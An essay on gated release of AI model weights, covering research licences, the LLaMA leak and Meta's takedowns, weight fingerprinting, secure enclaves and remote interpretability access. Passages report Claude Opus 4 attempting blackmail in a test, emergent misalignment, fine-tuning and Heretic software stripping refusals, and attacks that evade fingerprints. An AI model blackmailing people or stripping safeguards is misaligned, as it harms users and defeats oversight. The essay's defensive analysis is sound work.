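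Labs that never shared would have to open their internal records to show whether leaks were the reason. A memo proposing to send weights to universities, with a reply citing the LLaMA leak as a reason not to, would be better evidence than press statements. Records of leaks that never became public would also help, because other labs would not have heard about them and would make a cleaner comparison than they do after a famous leak. A lab might show such records to a trusted outside researcher if the results named no companies.

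## Whether agreements and licences hold

A research licence gives a lab little power to undo a leak. The lab can sue the person who accepted the licence, but that person probably can't pay much. It can also make copyright claims to get websites to remove the files, but it may not own the copyright. Agreements are more useful before anything leaks, because honest researchers can see from them what they may do, and universities have a reason to control who can access a copy.

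### The terms of four releases

In 2019 OpenAI published only smaller versions of GPT-2, an early language model, and let four research partners study the full model under contract. According to OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, Cornell University studied how easily people fall for machine-written disinformation, and a centre at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies studied how extremists might misuse the model. The University of Oregon examined its biases, and the University of Texas at Austin tested how well software could detect its text. OpenAI published the agreement for other organisations to reuse, and *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) summarises the terms.

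Meta used nearly the same licence for OPT-175B, a language model it offered to researchers in 2022, and for LLaMA a year later. Meta's *OPT-175B License Agreement* (2022) and *LLaMA License Agreement* differ mainly in the length of their export control clauses. Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* said the noncommercial terms were meant to "maintain integrity and prevent misuse".

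Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3 predicts the shapes of proteins and other biological molecules. The company released the model's code and weights in November 2024, according to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind releases AlphaFold 3 for scientific use* (2024). Researchers must request the weights through an online form, Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold 3*, which lists the main conditions.

| | GPT-2, full model (2019) | OPT-175B (2022) and LLaMA (2023) | AlphaFold 3 (2024) |
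|---|---|---|---|
| Who could get it | Partners that OpenAI chose | Researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry, on application | Researchers at non-commercial organisations, on application |
| Who accepts the terms | The partner organisation | The researcher, or an employer if the researcher has authority to bind it | The researcher, who names an organisation |
| Permitted use | Internal research from a list written for each partner | Non-commercial research, excluding military, nuclear, surveillance and biometric uses | Non-commercial use |
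| Passing on the weights | Forbidden | Allowed for the researcher's own non-commercial research, without sublicensing | Only within the organisation |
| Outputs | No commercial use | Same restrictions as the model | Users may publish them with a notice, but not use them commercially or to train a similar model |
| Publication | OpenAI reviews manuscripts 30 days before submission and can refuse only on safety grounds | No review | No review, but users should cite the AlphaFold 3 paper |
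| Security | None in the published summary beyond the ban on sharing | No duty to secure the files or keep them confidential | Google marks each file and keeps records of who downloaded it |
| How it ends | After the evaluation period, after 30 days' notice from either side, or if a partner doesn't remedy a serious breach | Automatically on any breach, or whenever Meta gives notice | Google can withdraw permission |

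OpenAI asked the most of its partners. They had to report on their work every four weeks and accept unlimited liability, while OpenAI's liability was very limited. OpenAI could negotiate these terms with four organisations, but could hardly do so with hundreds. The power to block a paper only on safety grounds may also have been broader than it sounds, because the summary contains no mention of anyone except OpenAI deciding what counted as a safety problem.

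Meta's licence for LLaMA was loose. It allowed researchers to "reproduce, distribute, and create derivative works" for their own non-commercial research, required anyone who distributed copies to include the licence, and did not require researchers to delete the files when the licence ended. A researcher who sent LLaMA to a collaborator could reasonably argue that this was allowed. Posting the model publicly is much harder to defend, since the licence was personal and many of the people who downloaded the model would have had no connection to the researcher's project.

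Google has since loosened some of its terms. AlphaFold 3's code originally came with a non-commercial licence, but Google DeepMind now offers it under Apache 2.0, which permits commercial use. The weights must still come directly from Google. The *AlphaGenome Model Parameters Terms of Use* (2025), which cover a later Google DeepMind model that analyses DNA, let recipients give the weights to other non-commercial organisations if they include the terms and a notice. Google seems more concerned about keeping this model out of commercial use than about tracking every copy.

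### What the law offers after a leak

A contract binds the people who agreed to it. If a researcher breaks a promise not to share a model, the lab can claim the resulting losses and ask a court to order the researcher to stop. The lab usually has no contract with a stranger who finds the file online. Meta tried to bind such users with a licence under which anyone who used LLaMA accepted the terms. But American courts generally want evidence that a user knew about the terms and agreed to them, which would be hard to find for someone who downloaded a torrent from 4chan.

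Copyright applies to anyone who copies a protected work, including people who never agreed to a licence, but model weights may not be protected. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a US appeals court confirmed that copyright requires a human author. People write the training code and choose the data, but software sets the value of every weight. The cost of training doesn't make the weights eligible either, because the US Supreme Court held in *Feist v. Rural* (1991) that hard work alone is not enough for copyright.

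The engineering choices that shape a model's weights are a weak basis for copyright, because no engineer chooses the value of a particular weight the way an editor chooses the poems in a protected anthology. The code and manuals that accompany a model are easier to protect, but a leaker can leave them out. British law may give labs more protection, since it grants copyright in some computer-generated works to the person who arranged for their creation.

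*The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025) argues that the weakness of copyright also undermines the licences. If nobody owns a copyright in the weights, it is unclear what the lab is licensing. A researcher's promise might still count as a contract, but federal copyright law can override a contract claim that gives much the same protection as copyright. Henderson and Lemley think that recent American court decisions make this more of a problem for AI labs, and that terms meant to stop competition are even less likely to survive than terms meant to stop misuse.

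Courts have ruled on weights mainly in disputes over training data, which do not settle whether a lab owns its weights. Knowing Machines' *Chabon v. Meta Platforms, Inc* describes a case against Meta in which authors argued that LLaMA was itself an unauthorised adaptation of their books. Judge Vince Chhabria called that theory "nonsensical" in November 2023 (quoted in Willison, 2023). Meta won again in June 2025, when a court found that its training on 13 authors' books was fair use, which needs no permission. According to Sookman (2025), in *Meta copyright AI success in recent legal battles*, the court considered the use so transformative that the authors needed to win decisively on market harm.

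European courts have disagreed about whether a model's weights contain copies of the works it was trained on. In November 2025 the High Court in London held in *Getty Images v Stability AI* that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of its training images. A week later a Munich court held in *GEMA v OpenAI* that a model which had memorised song lyrics did contain copies of them. Under the Munich court's view, someone who reposts a leaked model might be liable to songwriters even without being liable to the lab.

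Trade secret law suits weights better than copyright does, because it does not require a human author. It protects information that is valuable because it is secret, if the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. In the United States, a lab can sue anyone who took the secret improperly or received it with reason to know that somebody had broken a duty of confidence. The lab can claim its own losses, the wrongdoer's gains or a reasonable fee, and a court can add up to twice that amount if the wrongdoing was deliberate and malicious.

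Gated release weakens trade secret protection from the start. Meta's LLaMA licence had no confidentiality clause, so a court might doubt that Meta was treating the model as a secret. After a leak, the protection fades as the file spreads. The lab can still sue whoever made the secret public, but someone who downloads a file that has been on hundreds of websites for months is not taking a secret.

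Henderson and Lemley expect laws against hacking to offer labs only limited help. Someone who downloads a leaked model from a torrent never accesses the lab's computers.

### Meta's takedown notices

Meta relied on copyright after the LLaMA leak. On 20 March 2023, about two and a half weeks after the torrent appeared, a company acting for Meta sent GitHub a notice under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which lets copyright owners ask websites to remove material. The company alleged in the notice (Meta, 2023) that all or most copies of the named project infringed in the same way, so GitHub applied the notice to all 403 repositories (project folders) in the network.

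Most of the repositories in that count probably held tools or instructions for getting the weights from somewhere else, rather than the weights themselves. GitHub blocks files larger than 100 megabytes, and every version of LLaMA is far larger than that. Meta had also targeted llama-dl, a download tool by Shawn Presser, who had hosted a copy of the models on Cloudflare.

Presser's project filed a counter-notice on 31 March, denying that the removed material infringed any copyright. GitHub's *DMCA Takedown Policy* describes counter-notices as a way to restore material removed by mistake. The complainant normally has 10 to 14 business days to go to court before the host puts the material back. Meta is not known to have sued, so the dispute did not produce a ruling on whether it owned the weights.

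A takedown notice can work even if the copyright behind it is doubtful. A website that follows the DMCA's procedure is not liable for what its users post, so GitHub has a good reason to comply quickly and little reason to investigate who owns a set of weights. The person who posted them can object, but then risks being sued by a company with far more money.

A legal notice is sometimes enough to get altered models taken down. AI-Radar's *Meta's Legal Notice and Heretic's Response* reports that Meta sent one to Heretic, a project whose software removes models' trained refusals, over altered versions of Llama. Heretic deleted these versions from every repository it controlled, but could not remove other people's copies. Meta had published the original Llama weights, so the notice concerned how people used an open model.

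Meta's reliance on copyright was awkward because the company was also arguing that it could train on other people's books without permission. Business Insider pointed this out, according to Plagiarism Today's *3 Count*. Henderson and Lemley see "a certain hypocrisy" in labs that call training on the public's data fair use and then try to stop others from doing the same. A judge could still accept both of Meta's positions, because whether training is lawful is a separate legal question from whether the resulting model has a human author.

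### One leak, followed through

Suppose a doctoral student applies for a gated model and accepts terms that forbid sharing and require confidentiality. The student gives a copy to a friend at another university, who promises to keep it private but posts it on a public website. Five thousand people download it before the site removes it. The table shows roughly what each party's legal position would be under American law.

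| Who | Contract | Trade secret | Copyright, if the weights have any | What the lab might get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The student | Liable to the lab | Liable for breaking confidence | Liable for copying without permission | A court order and perhaps some money |
| The student's university | Liable only if it accepted the terms | Perhaps liable if the student was acting as its employee | Perhaps liable for the same reason | Help with the investigation, and money if it signed |
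| The friend | Liable to the student, but probably not to the lab | Liable if the friend knew, or should have known, that the model was confidential | Liable for copying and posting | A court order and perhaps some money |
| People who downloaded it | Probably not liable | Early ones may be liable if they knew about the leak | Liable for copying | Removal of copies they repost |
| The website | Not liable | Depends on what it knew | Protected if it responds properly to notices | Removal of the file |

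The lab's best claim is against the student, but it would struggle to prove a large loss. The lab charged nothing for the model, so it can't claim an unpaid fee. It might argue that the leak cost it $2 million in subscriptions. A court would then ask how many of the 5,000 would have paid for the model, and whether the student could have foreseen that loss when accepting the terms. Even if the lab won, few doctoral students could pay, and the lab might spend more on lawyers than it recovered.

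Copyright owners can sometimes win damages without proving their losses, but a lab probably could not do so for its weights. US courts can award up to $150,000 in such damages for each work that someone deliberately infringes, but usually only if the owner registered the work before the infringement. A lab would therefore have had to persuade the Copyright Office, before any leak, that a human was the author of its weights.

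Some licences also make researchers cover the lab's costs when other people complain. Under LLaMA's licence, a researcher who broke the terms had to pay Meta's expenses, including lawyers' fees, from any resulting claim or investigation. Read literally, this could have made the leaker, if they had accepted the licence, pay for Meta's reply to the two senators who wrote to Zuckerberg. It is unclear whether a judge would enforce that against a student.

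It matters a great deal who signed an agreement, because a university can pay more in damages than a student can. Doctoral students usually have no authority to sign contracts for their universities, so a student who clicks "I Accept" may bind nobody else. Under an agreement like OpenAI's for GPT-2, however, the institution is a party and has promised not to pass the model on.

Even then, the lab may find it hard to collect damages. Two of OpenAI's four partners, Oregon and Texas, were state universities, which can often claim immunity from lawsuits for damages in federal court. Google's AlphaGenome terms accept this kind of limit, since organisations don't have to cover Google's costs if the law exempts them. The terms also let Google seek a court order without first proving that it lost money. Such an order is probably more useful than damages if Google acts before the file has spread.

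### How well people comply

Henderson and Lemley found many examples of people breaking AI companies' terms. When they wrote, developers had suspended accounts, but none had sought money or a court order. Most of those terms applied to the general public, so the examples don't show how often approved researchers break theirs. Still, the lack of legal action suggests that a researcher who breaks a licence has had little reason to fear a lawsuit.

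Licence terms also tend to disappear as people adapt and repost models. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) traced licences across 364,000 datasets, 1.6 million models and 140,000 software projects. In 35.5% of cases where a project used a model, the project dropped restrictions that came with the model by adopting a more permissive licence. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) covered 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and likewise found that adapted models often had more permissive licences than the originals allowed.

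Carelessness probably explains a lot of this. A 30-billion-parameter version of OPT appeared on Hugging Face under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use, although Meta had chosen non-commercial terms. Hugging Face corrected the label after a user asked about it in *Facebook/opt-30b license*. A Ukrainian-language model on the same site had an MIT label directly above the notice that Meta's licence required. If even the official copy of a model can carry the wrong label, people who later receive the model can honestly believe they are free to share it, and it is harder to show that they had reason to know otherwise.

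Reposting a model can also let people bypass a lab's sign-up process without breaking the licence. Meta asked people to fill in a form before downloading Llama 2, but the licence allowed them to redistribute it, and others soon offered copies with no form. A lab that wants to know who has its model therefore has to restrict redistribution as well as its own downloads.

No partner is known to have leaked the full GPT-2 model, but this is weak evidence that the agreements worked, because OpenAI published the model in November 2019, about three months after announcing the partnerships. Even if each of the four partners had a 10% yearly chance of leaking it, there was a 90% chance that none would do so in three months. Partners also had less reason to leak it, since OpenAI had already spoken to more than five groups that had reproduced GPT-2.

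AlphaFold 3 better shows how universities behave when they take terms seriously. Applicants state on the request form whether they plan to give other researchers access, for example on a shared computing cluster, and four computing centres have handled this differently. The Ohio Supercomputer Center stopped keeping a central copy because of the terms, according to OSC's *AlphaFold 3*. The University of Hong Kong requires every user to request a personal copy, according to HKU's *AlphaFold 3*. At Oregon State University, CQLS, a research computing centre, keeps one copy for the whole cluster and adds users who forward Google's approval email. Michigan State University lets people use an institutional copy once they acknowledge the terms, according to ICER's *AlphaFold3*.

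These are only four centres, and their published rules do not show whether users follow them. But all four spent staff time or accepted inconvenience to comply with a licence for a free model, with no sign that Google had threatened them. They also interpreted the terms differently, so even careful institutions need clearer wording. Hong Kong's rule creates more copies than Oregon State's, and each extra copy sits in a folder that one researcher has to protect, but Google can connect each of those copies to one person.

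### Reputation, and how biologists share materials

Defenders of research agreements can reply that the agreements don't need lawsuits to deter leaks. A doctoral student who leaks a model may lose a supervisor's trust, face disciplinary action and find it hard to get a job. The university has a reason to investigate because it wants access to the next model. Google's AlphaGenome terms tie access to past conduct by requiring users to confirm that Google has never ended their access to the model for breaking the rules.

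Biologists have used agreements like this for decades. When one laboratory sends another a cell line or a genetically altered mouse, the two institutions often sign a material transfer agreement, which sets out what the recipient may do with it. In 1995 the US National Institutes of Health published a standard version, the Uniform Biological Material Transfer Agreement. An institution signs the master agreement once, and each later transfer needs only a short letter.

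The standard agreement limits the material to teaching and academic research. Only people under the receiving scientist's direct supervision may use it, and the scientist must refer anyone else who asks to the provider. AI labs could usefully copy that rule, since a student whose friend wants a model could then simply send the friend to the lab. This works best if the lab replies quickly, because the student will be more tempted to pass on the model if an application takes months. Google aims to reply to requests for AlphaFold 3 within two or three business days.

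A standard agreement doesn't make anyone share, though. *View from the Bench* (Walsh, Cho and Cohen, 2005) reports a survey of academic biomedical researchers in which about a fifth said their most recent request for materials had failed. Providers were often protecting their own work from competitors, and AI labs have the same motive.

A biologist who breaks an agreement usually gives the cells to one more laboratory, which needs equipment and skill to keep them alive, whereas a file of model weights can reach thousands of strangers in a day. Biologists also provide cells one year and receive them the next, so they all benefit from keeping the custom going. Academics seldom have anything comparable to offer an AI lab, so they depend more on the lab's goodwill, while the lab has less reason to maintain the relationship.

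An institution's signature does not guarantee good behaviour, as UK Biobank found when researchers broke its contracts. A leaker whom nobody can identify also suffers no damage to their reputation. Suppose a leak would damage a student's career by the equivalent of $200,000 if the student were caught. If the student thinks there is a 5% chance of getting caught, the expected cost is $10,000. If the student thinks the chance is 80%, the expected cost is $160,000 under the same licence.

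## Tracing and containing shared copies

A student's chance of getting caught leaking a model depends largely on whether the lab can tell its copies apart. Meta could probably have traced the LLaMA leaker through a personal download link, but only because the leaker forgot to remove it from the torrent. A fingerprint is harder to remove because it is in the weights themselves. A lab can also avoid the problem by having researchers use the model on a machine they can't copy it from.

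### How a fingerprint identifies a copy

*Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (Nasery, Hayase and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method. The lab prepares a different set of secret prompts for each recipient and picks an unusual answer to each prompt. In one example, the prompt is the start of a sentence about proteins playing a vital role, and the chosen answer is "as enzymes in the body". The lab briefly trains each recipient's copy to give the chosen answers, mixing in ordinary text so that the model doesn't get worse at other things. It then records which copy has which prompts and answers.

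When a suspicious model turns up, the lab sends it each recipient's prompts and counts how many answers match that recipient's list. The lab doesn't need the model's weights for this, so the method can work even if somebody has renamed the model and offers it only through a website.

Suppose 500 recipients have ten secret prompts each, and the lab decides in advance to name a recipient only if at least five answers match. It sends the leaked model all 5,000 prompts. Nine answers match the list of recipient 212, and nobody else has more than two matches. If an answer has a 1% chance of matching an innocent recipient's list by accident, the chance that a particular innocent recipient reaches five is

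Σ C(10, *k*) × 0.01^*k* × 0.99^(10 − *k*), summed from *k* = 5 to 10,

which comes to about 2.4 in 100 million. The chance that any of the 500 is wrongly matched is about 500 times larger, or 1.2 in 100,000.

The calculation for each recipient assumes that accidental matches are independent, so that one match doesn't make another more likely. That assumption could fail if the answers on a list have something in common. If one recipient's answers all used British spelling, a copy that somebody else had trained further on British text might match several of them.

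The result also depends heavily on the 1% chance assumed for each prompt. Nasery and colleagues found that an unmarked model gave their chosen answers a probability of 1.4% on average, which would raise the chance of a false match among the 500 to about 6 in 100,000. At 10% per prompt, a false match would be more likely than not. A lab should therefore test the prompts on unmarked models first and discard any that often produce the chosen answer.

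A lab can get a firmer guarantee by choosing each answer at random from *k* plausible options. An innocent recipient's chosen answer then has at most a 1 in *k* chance of matching, and the lab's own random choices make the matches independent. For *M* prompts and a threshold of *m* matches, Nasery and colleagues show that the chance of a false match is at most

exp(−(2/*M*) × (*m* − *M*/*k*)²)

With three options, five matches out of ten only guarantee that the chance of a coincidence is at most 57%, but 60 matches out of 100 bring that limit below one in a million for each recipient. Having more prompts also helps because the lab may have to reveal the pairs it used in order to prove its case, and anyone running a leaked copy can then block those prompts.

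A university might also suspect the lab of inventing the evidence. Hong, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *From Bits to Beliefs*, point out that someone who chooses the secret key after seeing a model's answers could make those answers spell out any identity. They want the owner to register a hash of the key with a timestamping service before releasing the model. The hash is a short code that commits the owner to the key without revealing it. A lab could also register hashes of its recipients' lists, so that a disciplinary panel could check that nobody had changed them.

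Even a perfect match shows only whose copy leaked. That recipient may have posted it, shared it with a colleague or had it stolen by a hacker.

### How well fingerprints survive

Fingerprints have to survive ordinary changes to a model, such as further training, compression and merging with other models. Researchers have tested this mostly on small models.

| Experiment | Models | Mark in each copy | After further training | After compression | After merging |
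|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nasery and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 1,024 pairs | 77% of pairs survived | — | 61% survived an equal mix with a related model |
| Prompt2Fingerprint, 2026 | 15 models, 0.5 to 7 billion parameters | One pair | Most models kept it | At least 94% of marks worked at 8 bits | — |
| Hong and colleagues | Three models, 3 to 8 billion parameters | 192 questions | Identity recovered every time | Recovered every time, even at 4 bits | Recovered every time |

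Nasery and colleagues choose an answer just outside the most likely options. A random answer would be more distinctive, but the model has to change more to learn it and forgets it more easily. Only 9% of 1,024 pairs with random answers survived under the same training settings. *EverTracer* (2025) likewise reports that an earlier scheme, HashChain, fell to nearly 0% after ordinary further training.

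With the better answers, Nasery and colleagues inserted 24,576 pairs into Llama-3.1-8B without a significant drop in performance. If each pair had a 77% chance of surviving, the real source in the ten-prompt example would still reach five matches about 99% of the time. At 60%, close to the survival rate they found when they inserted 8,192 pairs, this falls to 83%, so the lab would want to use more than ten prompts.

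Hong and colleagues rely on error correction instead of making each mark stronger. They ask the model 192 everyday questions that each have two reasonable answers, one counted as 0 and the other as 1. The answers redundantly encode a 64-bit identity. The 192 bits form 24 blocks, and the lab can still recover the identity if eight blocks are wrong or 16 are missing. About half the questions need no training, because the lab can assign the 0s and 1s to fit the answers the model already gives. The experiments encoded one owner's mark rather than separate marks for hundreds of recipients, though 64 bits would be more than enough to number every recipient.

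Marking hundreds of copies can be expensive if each needs its own training run. In *Prompt2Fingerprint*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead train a second network once to produce the weight changes that mark each copy. The lab types in a description containing a new prompt and answer, and the network generates that recipient's mark in a single step. In tests with 300 new descriptions per model, at least 96% of the marks worked. Two of the 15 models scored slightly worse on average on general tests.

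These results need some caution because each team tested its own method. Hong and colleagues found that the earlier scheme by Nasery and colleagues had a success rate of about 4% or less after merging, while Nasery and colleagues had found that 61% of pairs survived. The two teams merged models in different ways, so both results may be right. None of these experiments used a language model with more than 9 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest open models have.

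Fingerprints are harder to protect from someone trying to hide a model's origin than from someone just adapting it. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) tested ten fingerprinting schemes by attacking them as a dishonest company running a marked model might. The attacks completely evaded eight schemes, including the one Nasery had helped design, and largely defeated the other two, while keeping the model useful. But the team assumed that the owner could reach the model only through the company's service. If the weights are public, as with LLaMA and Miqu, the lab can download the file and run the fingerprint tests itself, so the leaker has fewer chances to interfere.

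### Recipients who work together

Two recipients who compare their copies can see that they differ, and may be able to combine them into one that can't be clearly traced to either recipient. *BlackCATT* (2026) studied models that several organisations train together, and found that ordinary marks could identify a lone leaker but not a group.

Nasery and colleagues give each pair to a random selection of recipients, so that any small group will have some pairs in common. The group can't find these by comparing copies, because all its copies give the same answer. In a simulation with 2,048 recipients, about 500 pairs per copy were enough to identify at least one member of a group of three almost every time. The number of pairs that guarantees this grows slowly with the number of recipients but very quickly with the size of the group. By their formula, guarding against a group of four takes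 about 25 times as many pairs as guarding against a group of three.

In *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models*, Fei, Dai and colleagues (2026) try to make collusion pointless by altering each copy of an image model so that it works normally alone but produces poor pictures when combined with another copy. A lab could use this against dishonest researchers and against an intruder who had stolen copies from two universities.

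### What Miqu's watermark achieved

Mistral is the only developer of a leaked model known to have said that the copy was marked. (Researchers use "watermark" and "fingerprint" loosely. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, counts watermarks in weights as a kind of fingerprint.)

In the statement VentureBeat quoted, Mistral's chief executive did not say whether the watermark identified the customer whose employee leaked Miqu. It may have, but Mistral had given early access to only a few customers and could also have found the source by asking them. The watermark did not prevent the leak, and people could use the model without removing it. At most, it helped Mistral confirm within days that the model was its own and find out where the leak came from.

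### Secure rooms and limits on outgoing data

A lab that wants to prevent copying has to control the computer as well as the file. The simplest way is a secure room, where a visiting researcher uses a machine with no internet connection and staff check any results before the researcher takes them away. The researcher can have full white-box access but has to travel, and the lab has to provide a desk and a supervisor.

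Remote access is more convenient, but somebody could copy the weights through the network connection it needs. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* describes a defence that relies on the large size of the weights file. The company limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights, and blocks suspicious traffic when an unusually large amount flows out. It also requires two people to authorise access to the weights. Anthropic announced these measures on 22 May 2025, according to *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (Crouse, 2025), and called the traffic limits preliminary.

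If a lab limits outgoing data to one megabyte per second, copying the 5.6 terabytes of Kimi K3.1 Pro would take about 65 days, which gives the lab plenty of time to notice. Copying an 8-billion-parameter model, at 16 gigabytes, would take under four and a half hours. The limit protects large models much better than small ones, which suits labs because their largest models tend to be the ones they most want to protect.

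It can also hinder research on a model's internals. Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, has 126 layers that each produce 16,384 numbers, called activations, for every word or piece of a word. At two bytes each, the activations take up about four megabytes per word, so downloading them for a 1,000-word text would take more than an hour. Researchers would have to do most of their analysis on the lab's machine and take away only the results.

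### Keeping weights encrypted while a model runs

Ordinary encryption protects a file in storage, but a computer has to decrypt the weights to use them, and whoever runs the computer could then copy them. Confidential computing uses special hardware to prevent such copying. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes a system in which Intel processors and Nvidia AI chips keep the weights protected in memory and encrypt them as they pass between chips.

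A lab could use such a system to put a model on a university's machine. The university starts the machine in protected mode, and the hardware produces a signed record of the software it has loaded. The lab checks that it approved this software, and only then sends the key that unlocks the weights. The university can run the model, but its administrators can't read the weights.

This slows the work only slightly if the software is set up well. On a server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, Asad and Grunseid measured a slowdown of about 1–3% when running models. Poor configuration raised it to 30–40%, and training on all eight chips was 10–13% slower. They work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in the technology, but *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek and Copik, 2025) found a similarly small slowdown of 4–8% on Nvidia's older H100 chips at ETH Zurich, a Swiss university. That slowdown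 shrank as the model handled more work at once.

Both results come from speed tests. Asad and Grunseid assumed the hardware was secure and did not test whether an attacker could get past it. They also used a single server, while the largest models need several.

The encryption protects the weights from the machine's owner but not from software running inside the protected area, which is a more basic limit for research. If the lab lets researchers run any program there, one of them could write a program that outputs the weights. If it approves only a chat program, researchers get only black-box access, even though the model runs on their own hardware. To allow white-box research safely, the lab has to decide which calculations researchers may run and which results may leave the protected area.

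### Inspecting a model from a distance

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service led by Northeastern University in the United States, already lets researchers study the internals of models that run on someone else's machines. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) explains how it works. A researcher writes an experiment with a programming tool called NNsight, which turns it into a list of operations and sends the list to the server. The server carries out these operations at the chosen points while the model runs, and returns only the values the researcher asked to save.

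In one example, an experiment raises the activity of three units inside Llama-3.1-8B, which makes the model write "lie" instead of "truth". The researcher needs only a few lines of code and does not have to download the model. Several people can run experiments on the same loaded copy, which spreads the cost of the hardware.

Few academics can run large models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues examined 184 papers on the internals of language models and found that about 61% of those published since February 2023 used weak models, even though much better open ones were available.

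The US National Science Foundation awarded Northeastern $9 million for NDIF, according to NCSA's *DeltaAI Utilized in Groundbreaking Research Project to Democratize AI*. NDIF is now open and free to educational and research users with a US affiliation or collaborator. *eDIF* (2025) describes a European counterpart that uses the same design on smaller Nvidia chips.

NDIF hosts models whose weights are already public, so it saves researchers the expense of running them but does not give access to closed models. A lab could build a similar service for a private model, as UK Biobank has done for its health data, but would need stricter controls. NNsight lets researchers inspect and change a model's weights as well as its activations, which is harmless if anyone can download the model. With a private model, the lab would have to block requests for the weights and watch for researchers collecting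 enough activations or gradients to reconstruct parts of it. Each restriction would rule out some experiments, but much research could still go ahead.

### Deterrence or control

Fingerprints can make people less willing to leak a model, but they don't stop anyone from copying it. Suppose fingerprints halve each recipient's yearly chance of leaking, from 0.5% to 0.25%. With 20 recipients, the chance of at least one leak in a year falls from about 10% to 5%. With 500, it falls only from 92% to 71%. Even halving the risk may be optimistic, because the threat of discovery does not deter an intruder, and it deters careless people only if they think about it beforehand.

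Containing the weights lets a lab prevent most copying, but it also lets the lab cut off researchers' access, which it could not do if they had their own copies. Even if a university stores the encrypted file on its own machine, the lab can refuse to send the key the next time the machine starts, unless it has agreed to let a trusted third party hold the key.

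## How much research needs the weights themselves

Researchers can do most kinds of work on an AI model without a copy of its weights if the lab gives them enough access to the model on its own machines. Labs usually give much less access than that, so academics do a lot of their research on models they can download. Their findings may not hold for the closed models that most people use.

### What each kind of study requires

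Researchers can test a model's behaviour by sending it queries, without access to its weights. Scale AI, a company that evaluates models and supplies training data, describes one such test from 2025 in *I'm Afraid I Can't Let You Do That*. Anthropic had reported that its model Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail a fictional user during a test. Scale AI gave Opus 4 and two other models a similar story, told through invented emails, and watched what they did.

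Some studies also need the probabilities behind a model's answers. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) compared the probabilities that Anthropic's models gave to multiple-choice answers with how often those answers were right. The larger models were fairly well calibrated, meaning answers they rated 80% likely were right about 80% of the time.

Fine-tuning changes the weights, but a lab can do it for a researcher. For *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-4o, whose weights they never held, on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then sometimes gave alarming answers to unrelated questions, such as saying that AI should enslave humans.

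Researchers can use the same method to test whether someone could remove a model's safeguards. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) found that training OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20, undid most of its refusals. Labs can also learn from these tests what people could do with a leaked copy of the model.

Researchers need a model's activations to analyse its internal activity. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, recorded activations while Llama 2 models read the names of places and events. They could estimate from the activations alone where a place was and when an event had happened. They used public weights, but a lab could have hosted the same experiment without releasing the weights.

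Replicating a model's training requires the method, the data and a lot of computing power, but the finished weights are little help. In August 2019, while OpenAI was still withholding the full GPT-2, two recent graduates of Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, trained their own version with about $50,000 of computing. They assembled the training data by following OpenAI's description.

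Casper and colleagues list ten evaluation techniques that work on the model itself, from test questions to the study of its internals. All ten are possible through an interface that lets researchers run any analysis but not copy the weights. A lab could make such an interface easier to use by giving researchers a mock model and mock data to practise on before they run their finished experiment on the real ones.

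### What researchers said they needed in 2023

Bucknall and Trager reviewed 66 papers on AI safety and interviewed 12 researchers for *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (2023). The table shows how researchers accessed the models studied in those papers.

| Research area | Model built by their own organisation | API only | Publicly available model | A mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
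| Alignment (making models helpful, honest and less toxic) | 11 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Evaluation | 5 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Interpretability | 14 | 0 | 9 | 2 |
| Robustness (resistance to attacks and unfamiliar inputs) | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

None of the 44 papers on alignment or interpretability relied on an API alone. Ten of the 18 papers by academics used only public models and five used only an API, while 26 of the 37 papers by company researchers used only their own company's models. The sample overrepresents companies because Bucknall and Trager began with papers from five AI organisations, then added papers that cited those.

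The interviews give some idea of which projects researchers gave up, since published papers can't show this. Seven interviewees, all academics, said that access often decided whether they could do a project at all. Seven of the 12 also mentioned abilities that appeared only in the largest models. One researcher wanted to study how a model keeps track of a word after a user tells it to call that word *x*. GPT-4 did this easily, but the open models of the time struggled, so there was little point in looking inside them to see how it worked.

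That problem has shrunk, since the best open models now trail closed ones by months. Eight interviewees also complained that labs reveal too little about how they made their models. Having the weights would not have prevented the mistake of one author, who attributed a model's behaviour to training on human feedback and learned after publication that the model had probably never been trained that way.

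Bucknall and Trager wanted research APIs and did not ask labs to send out weights. The APIs would offer output probabilities, fine-tuning, stable model versions, sets of related models of different sizes, and more information about training.

### Why queries alone can mislead

In early 2024, outside audits of leading closed models relied almost entirely on queries, which Casper and colleagues argued was not enough. A tester can send only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so queries can prove that a model has a flaw but not that it has none.

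Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model tells conservatives and liberals what they want to hear. The auditor could try hundreds of conversations and still miss the ones where it does. With access to the model's activations, the auditor could also check whether they distinguish the two groups. If they don't, the model is much less likely to treat the groups differently.

Queries also don't show which part of a system produced a result. If a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, the model may have refused, or a separate filter may have blocked the answer. The difference matters for leaks because a stolen copy of the weights would not include the filter.

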